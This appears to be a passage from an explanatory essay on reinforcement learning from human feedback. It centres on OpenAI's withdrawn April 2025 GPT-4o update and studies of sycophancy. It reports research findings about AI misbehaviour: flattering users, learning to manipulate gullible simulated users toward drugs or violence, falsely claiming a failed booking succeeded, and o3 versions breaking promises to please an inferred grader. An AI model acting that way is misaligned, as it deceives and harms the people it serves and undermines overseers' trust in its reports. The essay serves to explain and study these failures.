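Convenience explains this case much better, because Ziegler and colleagues described the trouble live collection caused them. It probably also explains the loss of other ideas. Choosing informative questions had sometimes made results worse, and keeping several reward models takes more computing power when each has billions of parameters. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, although they knew this hid disagreements. They also left out data from customers' finished products, partly because it was easier to get informed consent from people using OpenAI's own test page.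 This protected people's privacy, but it also kept the model from learning from what users did after reading an answer.

Pretrained language models made some of the old problems less important. TAMER had to estimate which of a car's last few movements a key press referred to, a problem that doesn't arise when a rater judges a finished text. Akrour and Wilson had to write features by hand, but GPT-2 had already learned useful ones from text. A pretrained model also starts with sensible behaviour, so comparisons made before fine-tuning cover more of what it will later do. This fits the finding that live feedback brought no benefit for cheerful and descriptive stories. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such tasks needed little data because a pretrained model learns to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

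Live feedback did seem to help with summaries, though, and experiments by Asghari and colleagues suggest that it can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a model needs. Pretraining made it possible to build a useful chatbot without continuing feedback, but that feedback could still help. Given the reasons that Ziegler and colleagues recorded, researchers probably moved away from live feedback mainly for convenience, and pretrained models meant they lost less by doing so.

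Neither pretraining nor cheaper data collection settles whose preferences the model should learn. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate problems that better versions of RLHF might solve from those that require a different approach. They put the use of one reward function for a diverse society in the second group. Ouyang and colleagues had trained a single reward model, although they wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once and suggested models that adapt to particular groups.

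### RLHF in 2026

Developers still train on preferences. Aouad and colleagues write that the training after pretraining typically includes learning a model of what users prefer, either explicitly or within the language model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, was an early system for getting some of the preferences from an AI model. In it, a language model compares answers according to written principles. In the first version, the model judged harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness.

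AI judges remove much of the inconvenience that led OpenAI to give up live feedback. They respond immediately, at any hour, and developers do not have to supervise them through a chat room. But a policy can exploit an AI judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's, and someone still has to check that the AI's judgments match people's preferences.

That risk is one reason to use checkable rewards in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that it used fixed rules for such tasks because a model can learn to exploit a neural reward model during long training. For general requests, the company still used reward models trained on preferences.

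## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, they know what they were asking for. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on this data when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling users what they want to hear even when the situation calls for something else.

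OpenAI explained the episode first in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

### What the update changed

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. The training includes reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward than InstructGPT's. This reward adds up several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles and whether users like it.

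In the April update, OpenAI changed its use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory (what it retains about a user) and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A reward can lose influence in this way without changing. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.89 and the flattering one 0.77. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, with 1.04 against 0.98. These numbers are invented because neither account gives the real weights.

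### Good results and a few doubts

The offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Four employees told them that users in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

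Experts at OpenAI also talk to each new model before its release, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

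OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its required pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was also poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would score well on both, so the good trial result was weak evidence that the new reward was working as intended.

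OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company had enough evidence to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

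### What OpenAI knows and what it suspects

OpenAI could take the contents of the update, the test results and the dates from its own records, but it is less certain about the cause. In its May account, it gives an early assessment that each change may have played a part and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there is no evidence of a broad effect. In its first notice, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges users had liked.

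OpenAI does not report in either account that it retrained the same update without the thumbs reward, which would show whether that reward caused the flattery. If the March version of ChatGPT was already too flattering, the reward cannot have been the only cause, because OpenAI had not yet added it. An older use of the same data may have contributed, since OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in its first notice as a regular part of how it shapes its models.

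### Do people reward agreement?

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had looked for causes of sycophancy in ordinary RLHF data. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

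The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training had probably contributed.

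*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, measured how often raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right, which weakens the idea that people generally teach models to flatter them.

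Less reassuringly, when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Anthropic's raters favoured it by 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, since they judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in models and topics, so the gap may have other causes.

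The same study gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A user's own messages, though, may show that this user is lonely or easily persuaded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained on feedback from its own users. They simulated the users because such an experiment would be costly and ethically difficult with real people.

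1. A chatbot that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to users played by another language model.
2. The simulated users' reactions became thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels.
3. An algorithm called KTO made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. It doesn't need pairs of answers, so it suits this kind of data.
4. The new version of the chatbot talked to more users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

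At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit by behaving badly. Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with extreme political views. In another task it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

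In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users exploitable. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could also do this when the notes did not mention gullibility.

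Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

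The experiment shows that training can find people who reward such answers, if they exist, and that average scores may not reveal that it has. It can't show how many real people would reward them, because the simulated users behaved as instructed.

### Hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe training on real users' reactions. They name YouTube's 2016 paper among the recommender research that inspired their approach. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give an answer a heart, called a "love" reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart.

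They combined this reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Then they tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live requests each.

| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

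The 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing. Training favoured ending conversations early because the praise came at the end, whereas Knox and Stone's agents had avoided finishing a task because the praise would stop.

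The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset those lower scores. OpenAI believes a similar arrangement failed in its April update.

### Models that work out what their grader wants

A model can learn to write "bye" or to flatter without having any beliefs about who is judging it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether models also act on beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

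They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing the task.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers found a similar upward trend, on average, in the effect of these beliefs on the model's choice of coding style.

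This suggests a further risk in training on users' reactions. A model that can infer what its judge rewards may not need to discover each form of flattery by trial and error. The evidence about GPT-4o is indirect, because the grader here was a program and released models do get safety training.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to take their side or not to.

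People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated the flattering chatbot about 9% higher for quality. In another experiment, flattery had much the same effect whether the tone was warm or neutral and machine-like, so making the tone less warm would probably not solve the problem. The experiments measured what people intended to do after one exchange, not what they did.

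Feedback from Claude's users fits these results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and a thumbs-up given earlier cannot reflect that regret.

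### Which earlier warning fits

The closest precedent for the suspected training error is the Cambridge telephone system, whose callers often rated failed calls as successes. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but in its new reward OpenAI treated it as a sign that the answer was good. The telephone system's competence had misled its callers, whereas flattery can raise ratings directly, and training on those ratings then produces more flattery.

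The decision to release the update looks more like YouTube's early reliance on watch time, because one point in the update's favour was that people came back to it daily. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. But Cheng's participants also wanted to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise.

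Cobot's builders had worried that a few enthusiastic users would decide how it treated everyone else. It is hard to say whether that happened with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's accounts don't describe who pressed the buttons. Such users probably weren't the only cause, since the trial also counted how often people returned, including those who never pressed a button. The concern applies better to Meta's experiment, where hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding and personal writing, but changed the chatbot's tone for everyone.

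Users may also have tired of repeated compliments over longer conversations, as MILABOT's users did of its generic replies. This could help explain why an update that trial users liked drew complaints within two days, though the people who complained were not a representative sample either.

### Why developers still want users' reactions

Hired raters have weaknesses that users don't. Han and colleagues point out that raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Users bring real tasks and can often tell whether the answer worked, for instance because the code ran. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also made the flattery in the April update obvious after the offline tests had missed it.

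Developers can also use people's reactions to predict how much users will like a new model. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores, along with other checks, to stop releases that users would like less. This check alone would probably not have stopped OpenAI's April update, because users in the trial liked it.

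Reactions are therefore safer as a way to find failures than as a number to maximise. A thumbs-down can mean that the chatbot made a mistake or just that it told the user something unwelcome. A reviewer can read the conversation and decide which, whereas a reward built from the same button treats both as failures.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trial results look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

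In January 2026 Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, wrote that human feedback is still central to training chatbots, alongside artificial data generated from written principles. They were describing human feedback in general, not thumbs-up data in particular, and warned that most human feedback captures only short-term preferences. In October, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommended that developers check how often their data favors agreeing with a user who is wrong, and rebalance the data before training on it.
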